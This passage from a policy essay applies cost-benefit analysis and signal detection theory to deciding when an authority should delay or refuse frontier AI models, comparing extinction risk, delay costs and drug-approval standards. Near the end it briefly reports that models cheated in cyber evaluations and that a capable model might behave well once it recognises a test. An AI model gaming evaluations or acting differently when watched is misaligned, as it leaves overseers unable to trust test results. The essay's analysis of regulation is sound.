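Here δ is the risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones takes δ to be 1 per cent and η to be 0.01, which he considers a low guess. The right side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP would be justified.

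The model's main case is more optimistic about effectiveness. Spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half, bringing the risk down to 0.75 per cent. The country has ten years to act. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

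| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away, not 10 | 10.2 |

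Very effective spending lowers the bill because the country finishes the job sooner.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, such as an extinction risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, and zero in 33 per cent. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) writes for Stanford's business school. The 65 per cent is the share of assumed values that justify spending at least 1 per cent, and it would change if Jones had drawn from different ranges. No experiment has measured how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk of extinction.

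The runs in which the best budget was zero matter most for a gate. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case it buys roughly three dollars' worth, so if spending were a fifth as effective, the first dollar would buy about 60 cents' worth and the best budget would be zero. The best budget is also zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A delay is another way to improve safety, and *r* measures how well it works. Where *r* is close to zero, the delay isn't worthwhile however highly we value life.

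### What a false refusal costs

The largest cost of holding back a harmless model is usually the output it would have added beyond what people can produce with the alternatives. If an authority delays one company's model, customers keep the previous version or switch to a rival's, so society loses only the difference in output between the delayed model and its substitute.

Economists can't yet measure that difference well. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that by the third quarter of 2026 the surge in data-centre building had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock-market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent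 US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

Both estimates concern money spent on AI, and a 90-day delay to one model would not reverse spending on data centres. The delay would cost whatever people could have produced with the model, and Furman leaves such gains out because the signs of them are "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find small effects on productivity so far (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). They expect large and lasting effects but are very unsure of the size and timing. Forecasts also differ widely. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which apply the same formula to different inputs and reach very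 different conclusions.

A refusal could also cost more than the model's lost output if it frightened investors. Furman estimates that ending the data-centre boom and losing the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second. This estimate reverses the simulated boom, and a real crash could be worse.

The cost of delay must include the lives that delayed medicine and science would have saved, priced the same as lives lost in a catastrophe. Suppose a model would speed up treatments that save 10,000 lives a year. A 90-day delay that held all of them back would lead to about 2,500 deaths, a loss of $25 billion at $10 million a life. The loss would be lower if the treatments spent most of their development time in clinical trials, which a new model may not shorten. Wesseler and Zilberman valued the life years India lost without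 Golden Rice at $500 each, for a total of about $707 million. The American price of $10 million a life comes to about $250,000 per life year, which would raise India's loss to $355 billion. Using the high price for catastrophe and the low one for delay would bias the analysis in favor of delay.

The developer's lost revenue is the easiest cost to see and to count twice. Customers pay for a model because it helps them produce something, so much of the revenue is already counted in the lost output. Some of it also goes to competitors during the delay, which hurts the developer but not the country. A full account would also include any catastrophe the refusal made more likely, for example by leaving defenders without a tool they needed.

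### A 90-day delay

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would add 0.5 per cent to a US economy of $31 trillion, or $155 billion a year. A delay of 90 days, about a quarter of a year, would cost about $39 billion. Furman's figures suggest that the economy is now nearer $33 trillion, which would raise the cost to about $41 billion. The 0.5 per cent assumption is generous, since the measured effect of all AI on productivity is still small.

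The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 1 in 88,000. The delay costs each American about $114, and people commonly pay about that much to avoid a risk of that size. The $10 million figure is more reliable here than for a 1 per cent risk, because it comes from small risks like this one. At the lower price per life implied by the Covid response, the delay would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 11,000.

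If the disaster were a cyberattack that did $1 trillion of damage and killed nobody, the same delay would have to cut its probability by about 3.9 percentage points to be worth its cost. That is about 3,400 times the cut required for the first event, although people call both catastrophic.

| Harm | Loss | Cut in probability that repays a $39 billion delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the country dies | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 88,000 |
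| An engineered pandemic kills 0.3% of the population | $10 trillion | 1 in 260 |
| A cyberattack does $1 trillion of damage | $1 trillion | 3.9 percentage points |
| An attack kills 10,000 people | $100 billion | 39 percentage points |

An authority that asks for a delay because of "catastrophic risk" should therefore have to say which harm it means. The evidence for the cyber danger is stronger, but an authority needs far more of it to justify the same delay. If the gate removes 21 per cent of the danger, as in the earlier illustration, a delay aimed only at the $1 trillion attack is worth its cost once the model's chance of causing such an attack without the delay reaches about 18 per cent.

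Even a small cut in the chance of extinction can justify a delay, but the verdict depends on the size of the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, and a 90-day delay removes 21 per cent of one quarter's share, the delay cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 50,000 on the specialists' estimate and about 1 in 390,000 on the superforecasters'. The first reduction is worth the cost of the delay, but the second is too small. The even spread is a crude assumption, because the danger probably peaks when models first gain some new ability, and a delay at that moment would be worth more.

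The estimated cost of delay can change just as much. The example assumes that only one model arrives late. If every later model is also delayed, the country loses 90 days of whatever AI eventually adds to the economy. If AI eventually adds 20 per cent, that loss would be about $1.6 trillion before discounting. Reducing the risk of extinction would justify a delay that expensive only if the probability fell by about 1 in 2,200. Preventing a $1 trillion cyberattack could not justify it alone, even if the delay were certain to prevent the attack. If a developer keeps training new models while it waits for a permit, the cost stays near the lower figure, but the dangers that arise before release continue.

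### How much risk faster growth could justify

Some people expect AI to raise output by far more than a few per cent. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks what chance of extinction would be acceptable in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year, about five times the historical American rate. He wanted to find out which assumptions matter, and he does not offer the results as a recommendation.

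The most important assumption is how much extra well-being people get from extra consumption. Economists express this with a number for risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. An average American now values a year of life at about six years of consumption, so the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 per cent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses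 value as people get richer. With γ at 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction has reached 33 per cent. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years and a 4 per cent risk, and with γ at 3, after less than two and a half years and a 2 per cent risk.

The 33 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumed yearly danger. If that danger is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first year costs 12 per cent of consumption and brings a gain of only 10 per cent, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

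A second version of the model treats extinction as a one-time risk at adoption and allows for medical progress. The table gives the highest level of that risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

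In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3 as 2 per cent or less, but only the results for 3 are that low. At either value, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people in rich countries are already close to the ceiling on utility.

Longer life has no such ceiling. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, average life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cares only about staying alive does not care whether the threat is cancer or AI, and will accept a higher risk from AI if it reduces the risk from cancer by enough. The tolerable risk therefore jumps to more than a quarter, even for very cautious people.

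This reasoning treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people find extinction worse and would tolerate less risk. He also compares using the AI now only with never using it. A gate allows a third choice, using it later when it may be safer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled. If a delay makes the AI safer and sets medical progress back only some months, the high tolerances in the last column are not an argument against waiting.

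Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)* (slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity), set a much stricter limit. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, discount future well-being by 3 per cent a year and set γ at 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 per cent, and certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. The limit on immediate risk rises to 45 per cent if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001 per cent if γ is 2, thousands of times lower than Jones's figure for the same γ.

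Most of that gap comes from the value of being alive used in each model. Jones sets it from the $10 million figure. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a minimum level of consumption and gains value as consumption rises above it, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Replacing their value with his, and changing nothing else, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent is a poor basis for a legal limit because it is so sensitive to this assumption, and the 16 per cent is also a poor basis because it depends on growth that no economy has ever sustained.

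Growiec and Prettner's estimate of what safety is worth holds up better. With logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 per cent. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 per cent a year, so after about seven years the remaining eighth would exceed everything people consume now. Growiec and Prettner contrast these amounts with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. That estimate is old, but spending would need to have grown several thousandfold since then to reach even 1 per cent of US GDP.

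### Whether to count future generations

The prices so far cover only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Jones adds just one future generation, as large as the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since its members would have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value at stake and raises the best yearly spending in his main case from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. In the 90-day example, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay falls from 1 in 88,000 to about 1 in 260,000. The figure for the cyberattack stays at 3.9 percentage points because the survivors rebuild and have descendants, so counting future people widens the gap between the two harms.

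People who would count future generations argue that when someone is born is no reason to care less about their life. Governments already accept this to some degree when they bury nuclear waste deep enough to protect people thousands of years from now. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasise that trillions of people may still be to come, and that extinction is the one disaster from which no later generation can recover.

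Opponents reply that someone who is never born loses nothing and has no complaint. Adding up the welfare of possible people also has consequences that many find hard to accept. Growiec and Prettner point to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happy one. A planner who maximised average welfare would avoid that result but might favour keeping the population small, in the worst case by killing people.

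There is also a serious practical objection for anyone running a gate. If an authority valued a trillion future lives at $10 million each, the 90-day delay would be worth its cost if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 258 million. Nobody can tell a reduction that small from none, so the authority could defend almost any delay, including one that protected no one.

Future people would also inherit the benefits of AI, so counting them does not always favour caution. In Jones's model of unlimited consumption, with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the tolerable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves them, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But the model compares adopting AI with never adopting it. A 90-day delay would take very little from people born a century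 from now. If it removed any real share of the extinction risk, they would gain far more than they lost.

An authority can often avoid the dispute over whether to count future generations. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, like him, find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies large spending to prevent extinction even with no weight on future generations. At the specialists' 3 per cent estimate, the benefits of the 90-day delay exceed its costs even if only living Americans count. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, they do so only if at least two future generations are also counted. In a case that close, the authority should publish the result both with and without future people, so that legislators can see that a moral judgement decided it.

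## Setting how much proof of safety to demand

Once an authority has estimated how much harm each error does, it still has to decide whether to approve particular models without knowing which are harmful. To do that, it must decide how much doubt about a model's safety to accept.

### The probability at which to refuse

Let *B* be the benefit people lose if the authority refuses a harmless model, and *L* the loss if it approves a harmful one, counting only harm that a refusal would have prevented. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the model under review is harmful. Approving the model has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Refusal is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

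*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the two errors cost the same, the authority should refuse only models that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a false approval costs 1,000 times as much as a false refusal, it should refuse any model with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. For the earlier 90-day delay, the threshold is still about 1 in 88,000 if the harm is the death of everyone in the country, and about 3.7 per cent if it is a $1 trillion cyberattack. (The earlier figure of 3.9 is slightly higher because it also charged for the lost use of harmful models.)

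Equivalently, the authority should approve a model once it is at least *L* / (*B* + *L*) sure that the model is harmless. It should demand 99 per cent certainty when a false approval would do 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, and 99.9 per cent when it would do 1,000 times as much. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, cites estimates that "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard in American criminal trials, means a probability above 99 per cent. For the worst harms, a developer may therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a prosecutor. When a false refusal would do more harm than a false approval, as was probably the case for Golden Rice, the required certainty falls below 50 per cent.

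### Turning the threshold into a test score

An authority learns about a model mainly by testing it, so it needs to know which test results should lead it to refuse approval. Kaivanto answers this question with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about when a noisy reading is strong enough to act on.

In the model, a test gives every product a score *x*, and higher scores are more worrying. The scores of harmless products form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful products form a curve of the same width with an average of *d′*, which is the test's discriminating power. The test is worthless when *d′* is 0, and when *d′* is 2, a random harmful product will outscore a random harmless one 92 per cent of the time. Even then the curves overlap, so every cutoff stops some harmless products and lets through some harmful ones.

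A score of *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a harmless one. Multiplying that number by the odds of harm before the test, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the odds after it. The authority should refuse when those odds exceed *B*/*L*, which is the basic rule again. Solving for *x* gives the best cutoff:

*x*\* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × [ln(*B*/*L*) + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)]

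Here *p* is the share of products that are harmful and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term, *d′*/2, is the midpoint between the two averages. The term ln(*B*/*L*) lowers the cutoff when false approvals do more harm, and ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) raises it when harmful products are rare. The formula divides these two logarithmic terms by *d′*, so they matter less when the test is better.

Suppose that 1 per cent of models are harmful and *d′* is 2. If wrongly refusing a harmless model and wrongly approving a harmful one are equally bad, the best cutoff is 3.3. The gate then refuses about 0.05 per cent of harmless models and catches only about 10 per cent of harmful ones. A lower cutoff would catch more harmful models, but harmless models are so common that it would add even more wrongful refusals.

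If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the best cutoff drops to −0.16, which is below the average score of a harmless model. The gate now refuses about 56 per cent of harmless models and catches about 98 per cent of harmful ones. Out of 1,000 models, it refuses about 566, of which about ten are harmful. About 98 per cent of the refused models are therefore safe, yet no other cutoff would do better. The same record would be a serious failure for a food regulator whose two kinds of error were about equally bad.

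The table shows how the best gate changes with the quality of the test when a false approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal. The last column adds up the harm from both errors, counting each false refusal as 1.

| *d′* | Harmless models refused | Harmful models caught | Total cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless test) | 100% | 100% | 990 |
| 1 | 97% | 99.8% | 980 |
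| 2 | 56% | 98.4% | 712 |
| 3 | 23% | 98.8% | 346 |
| 4 | 8% | 99.5% | 126 |

With a worthless test, the authority can only approve everything, for a loss of 10,000, or refuse everything, for a loss of 990. A weak test with a *d′* of 1 barely improves on refusing everything. Raising *d′* from 2 to 3 removes more than half of the false refusals and catches slightly more harmful models. Developers who complain about false refusals therefore have a strong interest in better tests, because relaxing the cutoff would reduce false refusals only by letting more harmful models through.

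These results depend on how common harmful models are. If only 1 in 10,000 were harmful, the best gate with a *d′* of 2 would refuse under 2 per cent of harmless models and catch 44 per cent of harmful ones. If the test were also worthless, approving everything would be best. GM foods were closer to this situation than AI is, because few products were harmful and the damage from approving a harmful one was much closer to the damage from refusing a harmless one.

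### When the test result makes no difference

Kaivanto divides decisions into three zones. In the red zone, the best cutoff is so low that practically any score would lead to refusal, so the regulator should intervene without waiting for a test. In the green zone, the cutoff is so high that practically no score would lead to refusal, so the regulator should let the product through. In the amber zone between them, the score could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

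The regulator must decide what counts as "practically". Suppose it treats a gate as red when fewer than 0.3 per cent of harmless models would pass. If 1 per cent of models are harmful and *d′* is 1, the red zone begins where a false approval is about 2,500 times as harmful as a false refusal. If *d′* is 2, it begins at about 180,000 times. The green zone also grows as tests get worse. If *d′* is 1 and the two errors are equally harmful, the best gate catches about one harmful model in 50,000, so the test is hardly worth running.

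When *d′* is 0, the amber zone disappears, and even a slight difference between the expected losses determines the decision. Kaivanto suggests this is one reason the public becomes polarised. People who do not trust the science act as if *d′* were 0, so those who most fear the product want it banned and those who most value it want no restrictions. The long deadlock over GM crops may be an example, but the member states would have voted the same way if Mampuys is right that they disagreed about values.

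Because *B* and *L* depend on what the authority proposes to do, Kaivanto applies the model to one measure at a time. A 90-day delay, a release restricted to vetted users and a permanent ban each have their own threshold. The authority first works out which measures are justified, then picks the one with the largest net benefit. On the earlier figures, the threshold for preventing everyone's death is about 40 times as high when a delay sets back all later models as when it affects only one. Evidence that justifies a short delay to one model might therefore be too weak to justify holding back the whole field.

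A regulator can also keep a product in the amber zone by limiting how widely people use it. Many countries do this with "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised, small-scale product trials that usually last about six months. Kaivanto considers them unsuitable for general-purpose AI models because such models have so many possible uses that nobody can list the consequences of each error.

This is a serious objection to any exact cutoff. In the example with a *d′* of 2, the best gate refuses 56 per cent of harmless models. It should refuse 16 per cent if the true value of *L* is a tenth as large, and 90 per cent if *L* is ten times as large. Better tests reduce this sensitivity but don't remove it. With a *d′* of 3, the range is 7 to 52 per cent. But the objection does not rule out the method, because an authority can work through one named harm at a time and publish results for a range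 of costs. Kaivanto also describes the model as a way to structure an argument, and does not expect regulators to apply the formula mechanically.

### How the best standard varies for medicines

Drug regulators usually fix their standard of proof in advance. In a conventional trial, a drug that does not work has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. By that measure, the usual limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

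An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), describes a trial in which half the patients receive the drug and the other half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either has side effects and no benefit or improves the average result by an eighth of a standard deviation, and the two possibilities are equally likely before the trial.

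The two economists measure the harm each error does per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Approving a useless drug scores 0.07, the average harm from the adverse effects of medical treatment in the United States. Refusing an effective drug does as much harm as the disease itself, which they estimate from deaths and years lived with disability in 2010. They also count the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug, and the delay to everyone else each time the trial enrols another patient. They then find the trial size and the cutoff that together give the lowest expected harm.

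| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For 20 of the 25 diseases examined, the best limit was looser than 2.5 per cent. Trials for the deadliest diseases should also be smaller, because patients die while they wait for the result.

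The analysis probably favours approval too much. It counts the full burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, as though the drug would have cured everyone, even though it assumes only a modest improvement. It also uses the same figure for side effects in every disease. A more realistic estimate would lower the limit for pancreatic cancer, but a dying patient with no other treatment would still have less to lose from a useless drug than a patient with a mild disease.

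For frontier models the same method gives a stricter standard, because wrongly approving a dangerous model would do more harm than wrongly rejecting a safe one. The risk also falls on people who haven't agreed to it. A patient with pancreatic cancer can choose to take an unproven drug, and its side effects harm nobody else, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would harm even people who never used it.

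Regulators have been slow to adjust their thresholds in this way. UCLA Anderson Review's *FDA Flexibility* describes the FDA's discretion to accept a higher risk that a drug will not work when patients are seriously ill. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign that the statistical threshold changes with the severity of the disease in the published descriptions of the agency's four fast-track programmes. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, a January 2026 commentary on a statistics blog, examines new guidance on trials that use prior probabilities. The first approach in that guidance is still to calibrate a trial to its rate of false approvals.

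The conventional limits have little to do with how much harm errors do. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that trial designers took their limits from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding a good drug. Kaivanto traces the 5 per cent limit common in science to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called it convenient in 1925 and printed tables for only a few such values.

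An AI authority that borrowed one of these limits could go badly wrong, partly because the limits restrict different errors. If it presumed each model harmless, the scientists' 5 per cent limit would apply to false refusals. In the example with a *d′* of 2, where a false approval causes a thousand times the loss of a false refusal, this gate would miss 36 per cent of harmful models and produce about five times the expected loss of the best gate. The drug regulators' limit of 2.5 per cent on false approvals would produce only about 2 per cent more loss than the best gate, but only by coincidence. If both errors caused the same loss, the drug regulators' limit would produce about 50 times the expected loss of the best gate.

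### How well current tests separate AI models

The drug trials also suggest how well a good test discriminates. Their size and the assumed effect of the drug imply a *d′* of 2.8 for the pancreatic cancer trial and 4.3 for the prostate cancer trial, and with these values Kaivanto's formula reproduces the published cutoffs almost exactly. Drug companies can raise *d′* by enrolling more patients. It grows with the square root of their number, so quadrupling the size of a trial doubles its discriminating power.

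Nobody can measure *d′* for AI catastrophes in this way. That would require test scores from models known to have caused one, and no such models exist, so the values of 2 and 3 above are only illustrations. The assessments of 2025 and 2026 do suggest that tests separate models well for some dangers and badly for others.

Tests of hacking ability separate models best. On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded every time. But the authority has to separate models that would cause a catastrophe from models that would not, and if it refused every model able to break into a network like the one in that test, it might refuse many that would never cause a catastrophe. The success rate also can't show which Astra model is more dangerous, because it was the same for both.

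The biological evidence is harder to interpret, because the written virology test suggested a danger that the trial with novices did not confirm. An authority relying only on the written test could not have known how many of its refusals were mistaken.

Tests for loss of control are probably the weakest. Models have cheated even in AISI's cyber evaluations, so scores do not always measure what the testers intended. A capable model might also behave well because it recognises a test. It would then score like a harmless model, and *d′* would be close to 0 for the models that matter most.

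Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests, each with a *d′* of 2, are together as good as one with a *d′* of 2.8. But a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise similar ones, so adding those would help little. Different evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour during training or internal use, would be more useful.

When a test provides almost no information about whether a model is safe, the decision depends almost entirely on what the authority believed beforehand. An authority that thinks 1 per cent of new models could escape control would refuse them all, while one that thinks the chance is negligible would approve them all. Either should admit that its decision is not based on the test result.

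### Whether catastrophe justifies any amount of caution

Some people reject this kind of calculation for the worst harms. They argue that human extinction would be so terrible that any chance of it justifies refusal, which amounts to making *L* infinite. The threshold *B* / (*B* + *L*) then falls to zero. Evidence can make the chance of extinction very small but can never remove it, so no test result could lead to approval.

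An infinite *L* also makes it impossible to compare precautions. A policy that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of extinction and one that leaves a 1 in 1 million chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer one. If refusing a model also carried some chance of extinction, for example because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic, approval and refusal would both have an infinite expected loss and the rule couldn't decide between them. Kaivanto connects such valuations with what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss still gives a very strict standard, such as 1 in 88,000, and allows evidence to affect the decision.

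The same division runs through the precautionary principle, the idea behind EU law on GM crops. It has more than 20 definitions, and Kaivanto compares three:

| Version | When to act | Who must prove what | Whether costs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | When serious or irreversible damage threatens, even without full scientific certainty | Not stated | Yes, because measures must be cost-effective |
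| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | When an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes are not fully established | The proponent bears the burden of proof | Not mentioned |
| Super-strong (Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth, to the US Senate, 2002) | When there is a risk of significant damage and its nature or likelihood is uncertain | Activity stays blocked until science shows that the damage will not occur | No |

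The weak version is compatible with the basic rule. It allows an authority to refuse a model on incomplete evidence if the expected harm is large enough. Taken literally, the super-strong version demands 100 per cent certainty, more than any court does. Some opponents of regulation make the opposite mistake. Kaivanto cites a 2019 report in which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Applying that argument without exception would make *B* infinite.

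Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use the precautionary principle to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty partly on the human right to life, and hold that it applies even though scientists disagree about the probability. If they are right, governments may not wait for certainty before acting, but the duty does not determine how strict premarket approval should be. A risk greater than zero would justify refusing every model only if *L* were infinite.

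In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a precautionary principle applied to everything would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. Yet he accepts that societies should spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, therefore defends a narrower principle, that precautions against the worst case make sense when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And for some dangers nobody can state a probability. The first two are reasons to do the calculation properly, since people who do it by instinct will tend to make *L* too small,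 but the third challenges the calculation itself.

### When nobody knows the probability

Comparing *p* with an exact threshold may seem pointless if nobody knows *p*. Sunstein (2024) takes this objection seriously in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asking whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for an answer. He disagrees with the economist Milton Friedman, who thought the problem unreal because people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but that wouldn't mean the dogs have good estimates.

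Another response is to treat every possibility as equally likely, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for their drugs. This was partly justified because doctors are supposed to run a trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better. Sunstein considers the general principle arbitrary, and it would have extreme results for AI. If an authority assumed that half of all models were harmful, and that approving a harmful model was a thousand times as bad as refusing a harmless one, then with a *d′* of 2 it would refuse more than 99 per cent of harmless models.

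Often, though, the authority only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting even if nobody can say which benefit is most likely. Similarly, if the threshold for a delay is 3.7 per cent and experts agree that the chance of harm is between 5 and 30 per cent, the authority should impose the delay. If they agree on a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent, it should approve the model. Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems have limits like these, and that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare.

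The decision is difficult when the range includes the threshold, as it does for the risk of extinction, where the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates led to opposite verdicts on the 90-day delay. One option is the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this reasonable when three conditions all hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

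Gardiner offered GM crops, alongside climate change, as a good case for his principle. Sunstein says the GM crops example now looks badly out of date. The mistake shows a weakness in any rule that sets probabilities aside, because someone still has to judge which threats are realistic, and that is a judgement about probability made without numbers.

Sunstein does not reject maximin, but he would first ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by guarding against it. Suppose one option's outcome could range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is less bad. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and the one between 10 and 15 is large.

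By this standard, the case for caution is much stronger for a short delay than for a permanent ban. The 90-day delay in the earlier example costs each American about $114, which nearly meets Rawls's condition that people care little about what they give up. Under a permanent ban, people would lose whatever the model could have done for incomes and medicine. People who disagree about *p* might therefore still agree on a short delay, if it has a real chance of making the model safer.

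## Working out how long a delay is worth

A delay is useful only if something changes during it, such as researchers finding out whether the model is dangerous or making it safer. Meanwhile, everyone else goes without any benefits the model would have brought. Another month of delay is therefore justified only if the information or protection it adds outweighs the benefits people lose by waiting.

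### The value of waiting for an answer

*Option value* is the economists' term for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for the development of wild land. Someone who leaves a valley alone today can still build there next year, but building cannot be undone. Building now therefore gives up the chance to decide with better knowledge, which is a loss even for a person who does not mind risk.

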